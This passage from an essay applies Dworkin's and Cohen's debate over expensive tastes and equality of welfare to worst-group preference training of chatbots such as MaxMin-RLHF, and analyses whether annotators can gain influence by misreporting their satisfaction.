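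In much of the essay, Dworkin asks what welfare could mean if people ought to have equal amounts of it. One candidate is success in getting what one prefers. Dworkin points out that people have preferences about their own lives, but also about how society should treat others, which he calls political, and about matters such as the progress of science, which he calls impersonal. If all of these count, a group with strong convictions about how society should distribute its goods could remain deeply dissatisfied however well its own members were doing. Equal enjoyment has the same problem, because people also enjoy seeing such convictions prevail and are unhappy when they don't. Counting only people's enjoyment of their own lives avoids this problem but creates another. One scholar will give up far more pleasure for creative work than another will, so making the two equal in enjoyment makes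 them unequal in something they may value more.

Another candidate measure of welfare is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. Dworkin imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar health and work, and about the same daily enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life has great value, while Jill has higher standards and thinks such a life, including her own, has little. Jack would score his life much higher than Jill would score hers, but Dworkin sees no reason to move money from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs about value and not in how they live.

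Measuring Jack and Jill against their own ideal lives doesn't help. Jack might believe that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, which would make his present life a small fraction of what it could be. Jill, who has no comparable dream, would then owe him compensation for having one. Dworkin concludes that a shortfall matters only when a person can reasonably regret it, and that people can reasonably regret lacking only what they were entitled to. Anyone who wants to equalise regret must therefore already know what a fair share is. If a fair share is an equal share of resources, then on this argument equality doesn't entitle Jill to more.

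The two best-known cases come later in the essay, and Cohen describes both. In one, Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for ancient claret and plovers' eggs, and then needs extra money to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin argues that Louis's having chosen the taste is an incomplete reason to refuse him, though it seems a natural one. Refusing him makes sense only if he is asking for more than his fair share, and "fair share" must then mean something other than whatever would make him as satisfied as everyone else.

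Dworkin uses the example of Jude to show that choosing a more expensive taste shouldn't forfeit all claim to help. Jude begins with very modest desires and needs less money than others to be equally content. Then he reads Hemingway and wants to watch bullfights, so he needs more than before, though still less than other people. If his new taste disqualified him from help, he would have to stay both poorer and less satisfied than everyone else. Dworkin's alternative, equality of resources, gives Louis nothing extra and gives Jude a full share.

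### Choice and luck

The main replies came from philosophers who agreed with Dworkin that equality of welfare was wrong but didn't think he had refuted every theory that counts welfare. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, proposes giving people equal chances to satisfy their preferences. He pictures each person's possible lives as a branching tree of choices, and calls opportunities equal when everyone's tree offers equally good prospects and everyone is equally able to choose among the branches. Once opportunities are equal, someone who gambles and loses, or who voluntarily cultivates an expensive preference, has no claim on others. Louis therefore gets nothing extra, even though the theory still measures opportunities by how far people can satisfy their preferences.

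Arneson also separates two meanings of the claim that people are responsible for their preferences. If it means that people fully controlled how their preferences developed, he thinks it is always false. If it means that they could change their preferences now, with some effort or sacrifice, it is often true, but supports only a limited refusal to compensate them. Society could still compensate people for hard-to-satisfy preferences up to the level they could reach by adapting.

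Cohen draws the line for compensation between choice and luck. Paul loves photography, which is expensive because few people do it, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap because many do. Paul can't afford his hobby, so his life is much less pleasant. Dworkin would give Paul no extra money, since he could afford to fish as easily as Fred does. Cohen would subsidise him, because Paul couldn't have helped disliking fishing. Cohen answers the demand for an independent idea of fair shares by replying that shares could be fair when they give people equal opportunities for welfare. In *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, Nicholas (1995) similarly objects that many of Dworkin's arguments presuppose his own resource-based theory.

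Jude's case is harder for Arneson's theory, which seems to keep Jude poor. Cohen's proposal, equal access to advantage, counts shortages of both resources and welfare. It would give Jude the money to travel to Spain, perhaps with a small deduction because he is so easily pleased. Cohen admits some discomfort with this victory, since it depends on a mixed idea of advantage that he can't define systematically.

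Scanlon denies that the history of a taste matters. He thinks an intense interest has the same claim on others whether it came from a conscious decision or a series of chance encounters. Cohen disagrees. If two people have the same costly and permanent interest, but one took it up knowing the price and the other acquired it before it became expensive, he believes justice favours the second.

Cohen later gave choice less weight. He still defended equal access to advantage in his essay "Expensive Taste Rides Again", according to Metapsychology's review of *Dworkin and His Critics*, which includes the essay. But Knight (2009) notes in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Cohen no longer held people responsible for every disadvantage they chose, and made an exception for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement of value. Someone may love a costly kind of music because she thinks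 it is great. Her bad luck is the price of tickets, and it would be odd to tell her to change her judgement because of it.

Dworkin replied that this approach either becomes plain equality of welfare again or relies on an account of luck that can't support redistribution. People's tastes are closely tied to their beliefs about what is worth having, and nobody chooses what strikes them as valuable. If every unchosen taste counts as bad luck, nearly every taste does. Later defenders of the welfare view deny both charges, and they can still refuse to compensate Louis, who deliberately acquired his taste.

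Rawls, Scanlon, Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen all reject the idea that low satisfaction is enough by itself to establish a claim. Their dispute over what else should count is unresolved, but a plain maximin over satisfaction leaves out every other factor.

### People who expect too little

Satisfaction can also make people seem better off than they are. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people who have lived with deprivation may learn to want little, and so report contentment where others would complain. A maximin rule over satisfaction could therefore overlook them. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Clayton and Williams say people subconsciously fit their preferences to modest circumstances, and they think it unjust to treat such people as no worse off than others just because they report similar satisfaction.

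Suppose that, in the running example, H's members have only ever used bad chatbots and are pleased with anything, so they rate A at 0.9 and B at 1. The maximin chatbot then always gives A, as it would if H did not exist. H's members may be poorly served despite their high scores, just as they may be well served despite their low scores in the original example.

Pairwise choices don't fix the level of a group's scores, so they can't show whether a group is hard to please, like the epicure, or easily satisfied, like the contented poor. Ratings would give developers the levels that a maximin rule needs, but those levels would mix both effects with real differences in service, and developers couldn't separate them using ratings alone. If people compare only poor answers, a reward model fitted to their choices also learns only which poor answer they dislike least, not what they would think of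 a good one.

### Is a reward a kind of welfare?

Cohen distinguishes two meanings of welfare, a pleasant state of mind and the satisfaction of preferences. A group reward is close to the second, since developers fit it to people's choices between answers. Developers who maximise the lowest group reward therefore apply Rawls's rule to something like welfare, which he refused to use as his measure. Rawls could point out that the epicure had the same income as everyone else. The worst-group objective includes nothing like income that developers could point to, so it is open to the expensive-tastes objection, which Rawls's own principle avoids.

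Reward corresponds only loosely to welfare, though. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that people's combined stated preferences may not track their welfare or what would be acceptable to do. They also object that developers treat judgements about a particular norm as all-things-considered preferences. For example, an annotator who marks one answer as more polite may not want to receive it.

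This looseness matters because of what Dworkin calls political preferences, which concern what other people should receive. Some annotators may reject every answer that explains contraception because they think no one should receive one. Their group's reward will stay low however well the chatbot answers their own questions, and a worst-group objective will treat the group as neglected. Asking annotators which answer they would rather receive themselves, and asking separately what others should receive, would remove some of this effect. It would not help with personal preferences that are hard to meet.

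Some annotators are like Jill. If two groups receive equally useful answers but one grades more severely, the severe group will look worse off in the ratings, and the maximin rule will train the chatbot to suit that group. Dworkin supposed that talking further with Jack and Jill could reveal whether they merely used the same labels differently, but developers who have only a table of scores can't do that. Even if they could, they would still have to decide whether a group with higher standards deserves more influence, which Dworkin denied.

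### What a taste costs when everyone shares a model

Louis's claret is expensive because it uses up money that could have bought something else. A chatbot's blunt reply costs about as much to generate as a friendly one, but users share the same policy. The probabilities of all the possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so making B more likely makes A less likely. H's taste is therefore expensive to the extent that M loses when the model moves towards it.

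This is closer to Dworkin's idea than it may seem. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Dworkin describes a person who forms ambitions "with a sense of their cost to others". Money is a way to track that cost, and the running example shows the cost directly. The table compares three versions of H. In each, the chatbot starts out always giving A, which M rates at 0.90 and H rates at 0.10. The last column accounts for M having 19 times as many members as H.

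| What H prefers to A | H's score for it | M's score for it | M's loss per unit of H's gain, per person | The same, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that hardly pleases H and that M dislikes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7 | 133 |
| An answer that H likes and M dislikes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 17 |
| An answer that H likes and M barely minds | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The third version of H is a small group with an unusual wish that can be met with almost no loss to the other group. The maximin chatbot would give H's preferred answer about 98 per cent of the time, and both groups would get a reward of 0.88. Training on average reward would also favour that answer, which averages 0.881 against 0.86 for A, if the reward model had captured H's wish. An objection to worst-group training that treated every unusual group as having expensive tastes would be wrong about this case, which is the one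 the researchers behind these methods had in mind.

Being hard to satisfy is also separate from being expensive. H in the second row is easy to satisfy, since one of the available answers would bring it to 0.90, but its wish is expensive for M. A group could also be hard to satisfy but inexpensive. If H scored its favourite answer at only 0.20 and M scored it at 0.88, H would have the lowest reward under every policy and would control the model, but this would lower the reward of each member of M by just 0.02. The objection has force when a group has both properties, as in the first row.

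The cost in the table depends on M's tastes as much as on H's, just as the price of Paul's photography depends on how many other people take pictures. It also depends on the developers. If the chatbot could see who was asking, it could give each group its preferred answer, and every number in the last two columns would fall to zero. Arneson describes a closely similar case. Two tribes are alike except that one uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus, and a government subsidises both. If the price of peyote rises sharply, he thinks the first tribe can reasonably ask for a larger subsidy, even though it remains wholly committed to its rituals. Similarly, a developer who merges two chatbots into one makes H's taste expensive, although H's members want exactly what they wanted before.

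That weakens the claim that H should bear the burden of its own taste, but it doesn't show that M should bear it instead. The tribe's case supports a claim against whoever runs the shared system, and the natural remedy would be a separate setting for H where one is possible. Where one isn't, the developers need some view of what each group may fairly expect from a shared model, because H's score of 0.10 is a grievance only if H was entitled to more. Dworkin found that equality of welfare lacks such a view.

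As a rough counterpart to equality of resources, the developers could give every user the same share of control, for instance by choosing a user at random for each prompt and giving the answer that this user prefers. The chatbot would then give A 95 per cent of the time and B 5 per cent. M's average reward would be 0.865 and H's 0.105. Neither group could gain influence by being harder to please, because the shares don't depend on satisfaction. H would still be badly off, and whether that is acceptable depends on why its scores are low, since Dworkin would give the blind child more than an equal share.

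### Did the group choose its taste?

Arneson and Cohen would ask how H came by its preferences. That is very hard to answer for a cluster, because MaxMin-RLHF groups annotators only by their choices, so a cluster has no common history and made no decisions as a group. One member may want short answers because she is impatient, and another because a screen reader takes a long time to read out a long one. Both make the same choices, so they are put in the same group. Cohen would say that their claims differ, but developers can't tell them apart from the preference data.

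The question of responsibility also arises for demographic groups. People mostly don't choose their nationality or first language, and Cohen remarks that upbringing usually determines a person's religion too. But a person surveyed in Egypt or Japan may have reached their view by reflection. A country's average answer mixes inherited attitudes with considered ones, and holding the whole group responsible for it would make individuals responsible for other people's choices. Cohen allows for degrees of responsibility, which suits such mixtures in theory, but nobody has proposed a way to estimate the degree for a group of annotators.

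Arneson's other sense of responsibility, which concerns whether people could adapt now and how hard that would be, is more practical. A user who wants a derivation and a source for every claim can often ask for them in the prompt. If the chatbot follows the request, the user has adapted by adding a sentence, and the developers have little reason to change everyone's default answer. This isn't possible in the running example, where the chatbot is assumed to be unable to learn who is asking. Many real disagreements over style are probably easier to resolve than the example because users can ask for what they want. Prompting doesn't resolve disagreements over what a chatbot should refuse to do, because one group objects to what another group receives.

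Scanlon's test is the easiest of these theories to apply to clusters because it doesn't require knowing how a taste developed. Developers can look at what a group's preferred answers have in common and ask whether that interest is urgent. A wish for answers one can understand is urgent, unlike a wish for answers without contractions. But someone outside the group must rank the interests, and the ranking may favour whatever most people find normal. Arneson observes that laws commonly take account of preferences that are deeply entrenched and widespread, such as the aversion to public nudity, and ignore ones that are easily changed and held by few people. A developer who copied this practice would discount rare preferences because they are rare, which is the neglect that worst-group training is meant to correct.

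### A rare language

Suppose now that H's members speak a language that is rare in the training data, and that they score A at 0.10 because the chatbot writes it to them in garbled sentences. They want what M wants, a clear and correct answer, but the chatbot can't yet provide one in their language. They are like the blind child in Dworkin's example of the will, or Arneson's Smith, who has the same tastes as Jones but must spend most of an equal share on crutches.

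Moving the shared policy from A to B would raise H's score by only 0.1 and ruin the answers for M. Better training data in H's language might raise the score to 0.9 without making M's answers worse, because the language of the prompt already identifies the kind of user. Annotators' time, computing power and model capacity are scarce resources that developers must divide, and devoting more of them to H resembles buying a wheelchair for someone who needs one. Extra weight on the worst-served group can then work as its supporters intend, as it did when Ramesh and colleagues' method shifted weight to two countries that the model had handled badly from the start.

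H's claim also doesn't depend on H being unhappy. Cohen argues that egalitarians would give Dickens's Tiny Tim, who is lame but cheerful, a wheelchair without first checking how miserable he is. By the same reasoning, developers should fix the chatbot's grammar in a rare language even if the speakers have stopped expecting better and rate the garbled answers highly. Testing whether the answers are correct and readable would detect the problem whether or not the speakers complain. A later section discusses guaranteed minimums of this kind.

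Some of these users may be able to follow an English answer, but only slowly and with effort. They are in a milder version of the position of a man Cohen describes, who can move his arms perfectly but suffers severe pain afterwards. Cohen argues that equality requires paying for the man's medicine although he lacks no ability. If developers tested only whether users could get the information, they would miss this burden, so they can't ignore users' own reports entirely.

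Needs and tastes are also hard to separate when preferences concern style. One of the simulated groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments wanted answers at elementary-school level. An expert might prefer such answers because they are quick to read, while a child or an adult who struggles to read can't use any other kind. A single group reward for "simple answers" gives the expert and the struggling reader the same claim, and telling them apart would require a question that wasn't on the annotation form.

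## Can a group gain by appearing dissatisfied?

Under a worst-group objective, a group that wants more influence has a reason to report less satisfaction than it feels, as H did in one version of the running example. Whether the group gains by lying depends on the rule that turns reports into a policy. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because a voter who backs the option she likes less can only help that option win.

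*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to preference training. A training method is strategyproof if every labeller (the paper's word for an annotator) does at least as well on average by choosing honestly as by choosing the way someone with different tastes would, whatever those tastes are and whatever the other labellers choose. The paper proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

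### How a lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF

The proof is an example with two labellers and two responses, a and b. Each response has two measurable features, and a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of those features. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0).

| Labeller and weights | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
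| Second labeller, true weights (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First labeller, pretended weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the lowest reward is 0.5 under a and 0.375 under b, so the maximin rule selects a. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, the lowest reward appears to be 0 under a and is still 0.375 under b, so the rule selects b. The first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

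The proof assumes that the model picks a single response. If the model can randomize between the two, the same lie makes it choose a with probability 3/7, and the first labeller's true reward is about 0.64, still more than honesty would give. The labeller does better by pretending to be even less satisfied. With pretended weights of (1/2, −1/2), they appear to get 0 from a and only 0.375 from b, so the maximin model always gives b. The labeller gains most by understating the reward they would get from their preferred response.

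### A race to look miserable

The same thing happens in the running example if the developers ask each group to rate A and B from 0 to 1. With honest ratings, the chatbot always gives B, and M's reward is 0.2. If M instead falsely reports 0.1 for A and 0 for B, it appears to be the worse-off group under every mix, and the chatbot always gives A. H can respond by reporting 0 for A and 0.05 for B, and the chatbot then gives A only a third of the time.

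| M's ratings of A and B | H's ratings of A and B | Share of A | M's true reward | H's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 (honest) | 0.10 and 0.20 (honest) | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.20 (honest) | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 and 0 | 0 and 0.05 | 33% | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.05 | 83% | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.15 |

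At each step, the group that reports a lower score for its favourite answer gets more of that answer. A group can't gain by reporting zero for both answers, because the maximin rule could not then raise its score by favouring it. If 0.01 is the lowest score above zero that the form allows, the process stops at the last row, where the chatbot mixes A and B equally.

The average reward over users is 0.53 in the last row and 0.20 when everyone is honest, so here lying benefits most users. In the version of the example where H truly rated A at 0.8 and B at 0.9, H's lie cut M's reward from about 0.81 to 0.2. So who is harmed depends on who lies. The chatbot would also end at half and half whatever the true ratings were, as long as M preferred A and H preferred B. By then the developers can no longer use the ratings to learn how much either group cares, which is why they asked for them.

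Training on the average reward is much less vulnerable to this lie. Even if H reports the most extreme ratings available, 0 for A and 1 for B, the averages are 0.855 for A and 0.24 for B, so the chatbot still gives A.

But averages can be manipulated in other ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues' result on arbitrarily bad outcomes concerns a method of this kind, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the labellers' total reward. In a version of their example with 101 labellers, 100 of them get 0.01 each from response a and nothing from b, while the remaining labeller gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Response b also has a large amount of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the remaining labeller pretends to love that feature as strongly as the method allows, b appears slightly better than a. The method then selects b, and the true total falls from almost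 1 to 0.01.

This shows that one liar can ruin the result of averaging, but only under unusual conditions. The other labellers' preferences must be so weak that 100 of them together only match one person's strongest possible preference, and some response must contain a large amount of an irrelevant feature. For MaxMin-RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove only that someone can gain by lying, not that the result can be this bad.

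### What strategyproofness costs

A developer might respond by requiring a strategyproof method, but in the worst case this greatly reduces average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average reward that any policy could achieve, however much data it has. With ten labellers, the guarantee is therefore at most a tenth of the best average.

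The proof treats a training method as a voting rule. Suppose k labellers face many possible responses. Each values their own favourite at 1, a common compromise at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. Choosing the compromise gives everybody nearly 1, while choosing one labeller's favourite gives that person 1 and the rest almost nothing, an average of about 1/k.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out most ways of reaching the compromise. A voting rule that involves no chance and can select any of three or more options is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning it always selects one particular voter's favourite. Allan Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance, showing that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. When many responses could be the compromise,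 a fixed pair will rarely include the right one, so the rule nearly always picks somebody's favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state the bound for average reward, but their construction also limits worst-group performance. The compromise gives every labeller a reward of nearly 1, so the best achievable minimum is also nearly 1. Under any strategyproof rule, the average reward is about 1/k, and the lowest reward can't exceed the average. A developer using a strategyproof rule therefore can't guarantee the worst-off group more than about 1/k of the best minimum.

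These are worst cases, with opinions arranged to make compromise as valuable as possible. The theorem also needs at least three options. In the running example, which has only two, the chatbot could let users vote, and A would win 95 to 5. That vote is strategyproof, but H's interests would have no effect on the chatbot.

### When answers differ along one line

The loss is much smaller when the options have more structure. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies where to put a public facility, such as a library, on a street. Each person reports where they live, and their cost is their distance from the library.

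If the aim is to minimise the total distance, the best location is the median resident's home. The median is strategyproof because a person who lives to its right can only move it by claiming to live to its left, which moves it further from their home. Groups of residents can't gain by lying together either.

The maximin rule for this problem is to minimise the largest distance between any resident and the library, which puts the library midway between the two residents who live farthest apart. With one person at 0 and another at 1, the library goes at 0.5. If the person at 1 claims to live at 2, the library moves to 1, where they actually live, and the other person's distance doubles.

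Answer length could work in the same way. Suppose one group wants answers of 100 words, another wants 500, and both are equally annoyed by each extra or missing word. The maximin length is 300 words. If the second group says it wants 900 words, the maximin length rises to 500, which is the length it actually wants.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz find the exact price of preventing this. Always building at the leftmost resident's home is strategyproof, and the largest distance is then at most twice the smallest possible. No strategyproof rule without chance can do better, for a reason that takes only a few steps:

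1. Suppose that some strategyproof rule always keeps the largest distance below twice the minimum. With people at 0 and 1, it puts the library somewhere, say at 0.6.
2. Now suppose the second person really lives at 0.6. The smallest possible largest distance is 0.3, so the rule must put the library strictly between 0 and 0.6.
3. That person could claim to live at 1, and the rule would put the library at 0.6, at their door. So the rule isn't strategyproof after all.

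A randomized rule reduces the factor from 2 to 3/2. It builds at the leftmost home with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the person at the right end claims to live a little further out, the midpoint moves half that distance towards them, but the rightmost location moves the full distance away from them. The midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen, so the expected gain and loss cancel. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof rule can do better than 3/2.

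Unlike the bound of 1/k, these factors don't grow with the number of people, because everyone prefers locations nearer home and so nobody can hold an arbitrary ranking. This is encouraging for developers who have to choose a single setting, such as length or reading level. Whole answers differ in many ways at once, so the general bound applies to them.

### The median of what labellers want

Kleine Buening and colleagues try to extend the median to answers with many features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses each labeller's choices to estimate that labeller's feature weights, with a margin of error. It takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature separately, then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable set of medians within the margins of error. The method is approximately strategyproof. A labeller may gain a little by lying, but the most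 they can gain halves when the number of labels quadruples.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Each labeller must also have judged examples varied enough to be informative about every policy the model might end up with, including bad ones, since a lie could lead to any of them. The strongest assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently. The best policy then depends only on whether each feature's median weight is positive or negative. A labeller who likes a feature that the median labeller dislikes can't change the sign of its median weight by claiming to like it more. A chatbot can perhaps adjust warmth and length separately, but not brevity and thoroughness. The assumption also fails in the example with responses a and b, where the model can gain more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second.

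The median also has a drawback for anyone who uses worst-group training to protect minorities. It resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly labellers feel, so it also ignores strong feelings that are sincere. Suppose that 95 per cent of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.01 and 5 per cent give it a weight of 1. The average weight is about 0.04, so even a developer who cared only about the average would want more of the feature. The median weight is −0.01, so the method removes it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the policy with the best average reward as labellers and labels increase, but the proof relies on the median of the labellers' weights approaching their mean. That happens when opinions are spread evenly around the mean, but not in this example, however many labellers take part.

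### Paying for influence

Money can remove the incentive to lie without giving up the best outcome. For the library, Procaccia and Tennenholtz suggest charging each person the distance between where the library goes and where it would have gone without that person's report. The person at 1 is then 0.5 from the library and pays 0.5, a total of 1. Claiming to live at 2 moves the library to 1 but raises the charge to 1, so the total is unchanged. No other report can lower it, because the charge is the library's distance from 0, and that plus its distance from 1 is always at least 1.

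Charges like these are modelled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes honesty optimal when the goal is to maximise total benefit. Payments achieve this less reliably for worst-case goals, though they work in the library example. Procaccia and Tennenholtz mention a well-known scheduling problem in which tasks are divided among machines whose speeds differ from task to task. The usual aim is to finish the last machine's work as early as possible, which is a kind of maximin goal, and no optimal rule is truthful even with payments.

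The larger difficulty is that if groups had to buy influence over a chatbot, H's speakers of a rare language might be charged for asking that it write their language properly. Procaccia and Tennenholtz cite political decisions and organ donation as areas where ethics or law prevents payment, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real uses of preference training.

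Paying annotators for good work is a different idea and easier to carry out. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat the developer as an employer who can't directly observe whether annotators put in effort or report truthfully. Good pay rules might stop an annotator from clicking at random to finish sooner. They would do less to stop misreporting by an annotator who cares how the chatbot turns out, since that person would have to value the payment more than the influence.

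### Letting a random person decide

A third approach drops ratings and asks people only which answer they prefer. One example is the earlier suggestion of letting a randomly chosen user decide each answer, which economists call a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof because a person's report matters only if they are chosen, and then reporting truthfully gets them the answer they prefer.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, place this rule in a wider family, in which everyone votes for one of two possible answers to each prompt and more votes for an answer never make it less likely. Every such rule is strategyproof because votes don't record how strongly people feel, so no one can exaggerate. In their general description, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person has a menu of possible outcomes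 that their own report can't change, and the rule gives them the outcome on it that they truly like best. Maximin violates this in the running example. M can get A by reporting 0.1 and 0, so A is on M's menu, but M gets B by reporting honestly.

Under their assumptions, including that rewards are weighted sums of features and that training prompts resemble the ones users later send, a single model can match a random dictatorship's average effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as the developers like. Ordinary preference training already comes close, because a model trained on pooled choices has the same average effect as asking a randomly chosen labeller to answer each prompt. Pooled training is therefore strategyproof if labellers always pick the answer they prefer, but less consistent labellers have a small incentive to lie. Someone who slightly prefers X, and would honestly pick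 it 60 per cent of the time, can shift the model further by picking it every time.

A random dictatorship can also greatly reduce total reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. This happens when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way, because the rule mostly follows the majority. They then estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (from 2,387 annotators). This pattern didn't arise in any of the four, so the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best total.

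That is useful evidence that honesty can require little sacrifice in practice. The evidence is weaker for intense minorities, because the estimates come from choices, which can't distinguish strong feeling from careful choosing. The rule also doesn't protect the worst-off. On the chatbot data, some annotators did worse under it than they would have if the model had chosen between responses at random.

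### Would anyone cultivate an expensive taste?

Pretending to be hard to please is different from becoming so. Philosophers who discuss Louis and his plovers' eggs often worry that compensation would encourage people to acquire expensive tastes. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow doubts this, and points out in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (2006) that many writers on the subject never explain why anyone would want such a taste.

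If society guaranteed everyone exactly the same welfare, a person would in principle be indifferent between cheap and costly tastes, because compensation would make up the difference. If it compensated people only partly, they would do better with cheap tastes, which give more satisfaction for the same money. If people with costly tastes get less from each extra pound, a society that maximised total welfare would discourage those tastes, because such people would be harder to satisfy and would also receive a smaller share.

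The running example has the same structure. When H lies, its true reward rises from about 0.81 to 0.9. If H's members really came to rate A at 0.1 and B at 0.2, the chatbot would still always give B, but their reward would be 0.2, so nobody who wanted to be satisfied would choose to have these tastes.

So the maximin rule rewards false dissatisfaction far more than real dissatisfaction. Kaplow does identify a weaker effect that would remain. People who expect compensation may take less care to avoid acquiring expensive tastes by accident, as people with insurance may take less care to avoid accidents. A group whose every complaint changed the chatbot would have little reason to learn to accept its answers. A leader who cared more about controlling the chatbot than about the members' contentment would have an even stronger motive to keep them dissatisfied. Kaplow's argument doesn't cover that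 case because it is about individuals choosing their own tastes.

### How realistic is the threat?

To gain by lying, a group has to know something about the rule and the other groups. With two answers it needs to know little, because M will never do worse than by being honest if it keeps its preferences in the right order and reports lower scores. When the choice is where to put a library on a street, a lie can backfire. A person at 1 who claims to live at 2 gains if the other person lives at 0, but if the other person also lives at 1, the lie moves the library from 1 to 1.5. Developers can make lying riskier by withholding the objective and the other groups' reports from annotators, but this also makes the process harder for honest groups to check.

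A group's ability to appear dissatisfied also depends on the form of the feedback. People who only choose between pairs of answers can't directly report that they dislike both. Kleine Buening and colleagues' example avoids this problem because a response with none of the features has a reward of exactly zero, so the weights learned from enough varied comparisons determine how satisfied a labeller appears. Neural reward models have no such fixed zero, so a group choosing between pairs would have trouble predicting how its choices affect its apparent satisfaction. Asking for ratings instead would let groups lie about their satisfaction directly.

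Ramesh and colleagues' method compares losses instead of rewards, but a group can still game it in a more roundabout way. Suppose the model can't see which group is asking. On one question, the first group picks X 95 per cent of the time and the second picks Y 95 per cent of the time. On another question, both groups pick Y 95 per cent of the time. With honest labels, minimising the worst group's loss gives X a share of 50 per cent on the first question and 5 per cent on the second. If the first group answers the second question at random, its loss rises, so the method gives it more weight. This raises X's share to 59 per cent on the first question, but also to 32 per cent on the second, where the group doesn't want it. The group gains overall only if the first question matters to it more than about three times as much as the second.

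Coordination is probably the hardest part. With 30 annotators to a group, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, one liar would supply only a thirtieth of the group's data. But MaxMin-RLHF forms its groups from people's choices, so if a few annotators agreed to choose in the same peculiar way, and the developers had allowed for enough groups, the liars could end up with their own group. Under the maximin rule, that group would count as much as any other. Under ordinary training, a bloc of 1 per cent of annotators supplies 1 per cent of the data, however closely its members agree. Groups defined by nationality are harder to manipulate this way, since the liars would have to change a whole country's average answers. Limits on how much weight any group can hold, which a later section considers, would also limit what the liars could gain.

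Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport strategically to amplify biases or promote narratives they favour, though they describe no actual case. They prove that the incentive exists, but its size in practice depends on who gives the feedback and what they hope to get from it. Hired annotators who will never use the chatbot have little to gain by pretending to be dissatisfied. The risk would be greater if a developer announced a worst-group objective and invited organised groups to rate the chatbot, because those groups would know the rule, care about the result and already have a way to agree on what to report.

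## What should happen when the worst-off group wants something harmful?

A group can report its dissatisfaction honestly and still have no claim to relief. In the harmful version of the running example, H's members score A at 0.10 because it treats a third group, T, with ordinary respect, and they score B at 0.20 only because it mildly demeans T. The maximin chatbot still gives B every time, so every answer demeans T.

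Suppose instead that A is full of jokes at H's expense, which M enjoys, and that B is duller and has fewer of them. H would again score A at 0.10 and B at 0.20, and M would again score A at 0.90 and B at 0.20. Here, H is the kind of group that worst-group training should protect.

Both stories produce the same rewards and the same pairwise choices. A reward model can't distinguish them because it turns each answer into a single number, and a low number may mean that an answer hurts H or that it fails to hurt someone else. Anyone who read A and B would see the difference. Developers who want to treat the two cases differently need to know more than the rewards, such as what the answers contain or why annotators chose them.

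### What happens to the group that B demeans

Suppose T's members score A at 0.90 and B at 0, and 90 of every 100 users are in M, five in H and five in T. The result depends on how the developers count T.

| How the developers count T | Share of A | M's reward | H's reward | T's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T gives no ratings | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| T's ratings are pooled with M's | 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
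| T is a group of its own | 20% | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

MaxMin-RLHF could easily pool T with M, since both prefer A. But even when T is a separate group, four out of five of the chatbot's answers demean it. H and T then tie for the lowest reward, and H gets 90 per cent of the weight even though it cares much less about the difference between the answers.

T could do even worse if its members had adapted their preferences to such treatment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) raises this problem for systems that learn from preferences. If T's members scored B at 0.60, H would be the worst-off group under every mix, and the chatbot would go back to always giving B.

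Training on average reward would choose A in all of these cases, but it doesn't always protect against prejudice. Suppose H doesn't exist, and the other 95 users enjoy seeing T demeaned, scoring A at 0.70 and B at 0.90. The average is 0.71 for A and about 0.86 for B, so average training gives B every time, while the maximin chatbot gives A 82 per cent of the time. Averaging protects T from a small hostile group but not from a large one, and in these examples maximin does roughly the reverse.

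### Offensive tastes and expensive tastes

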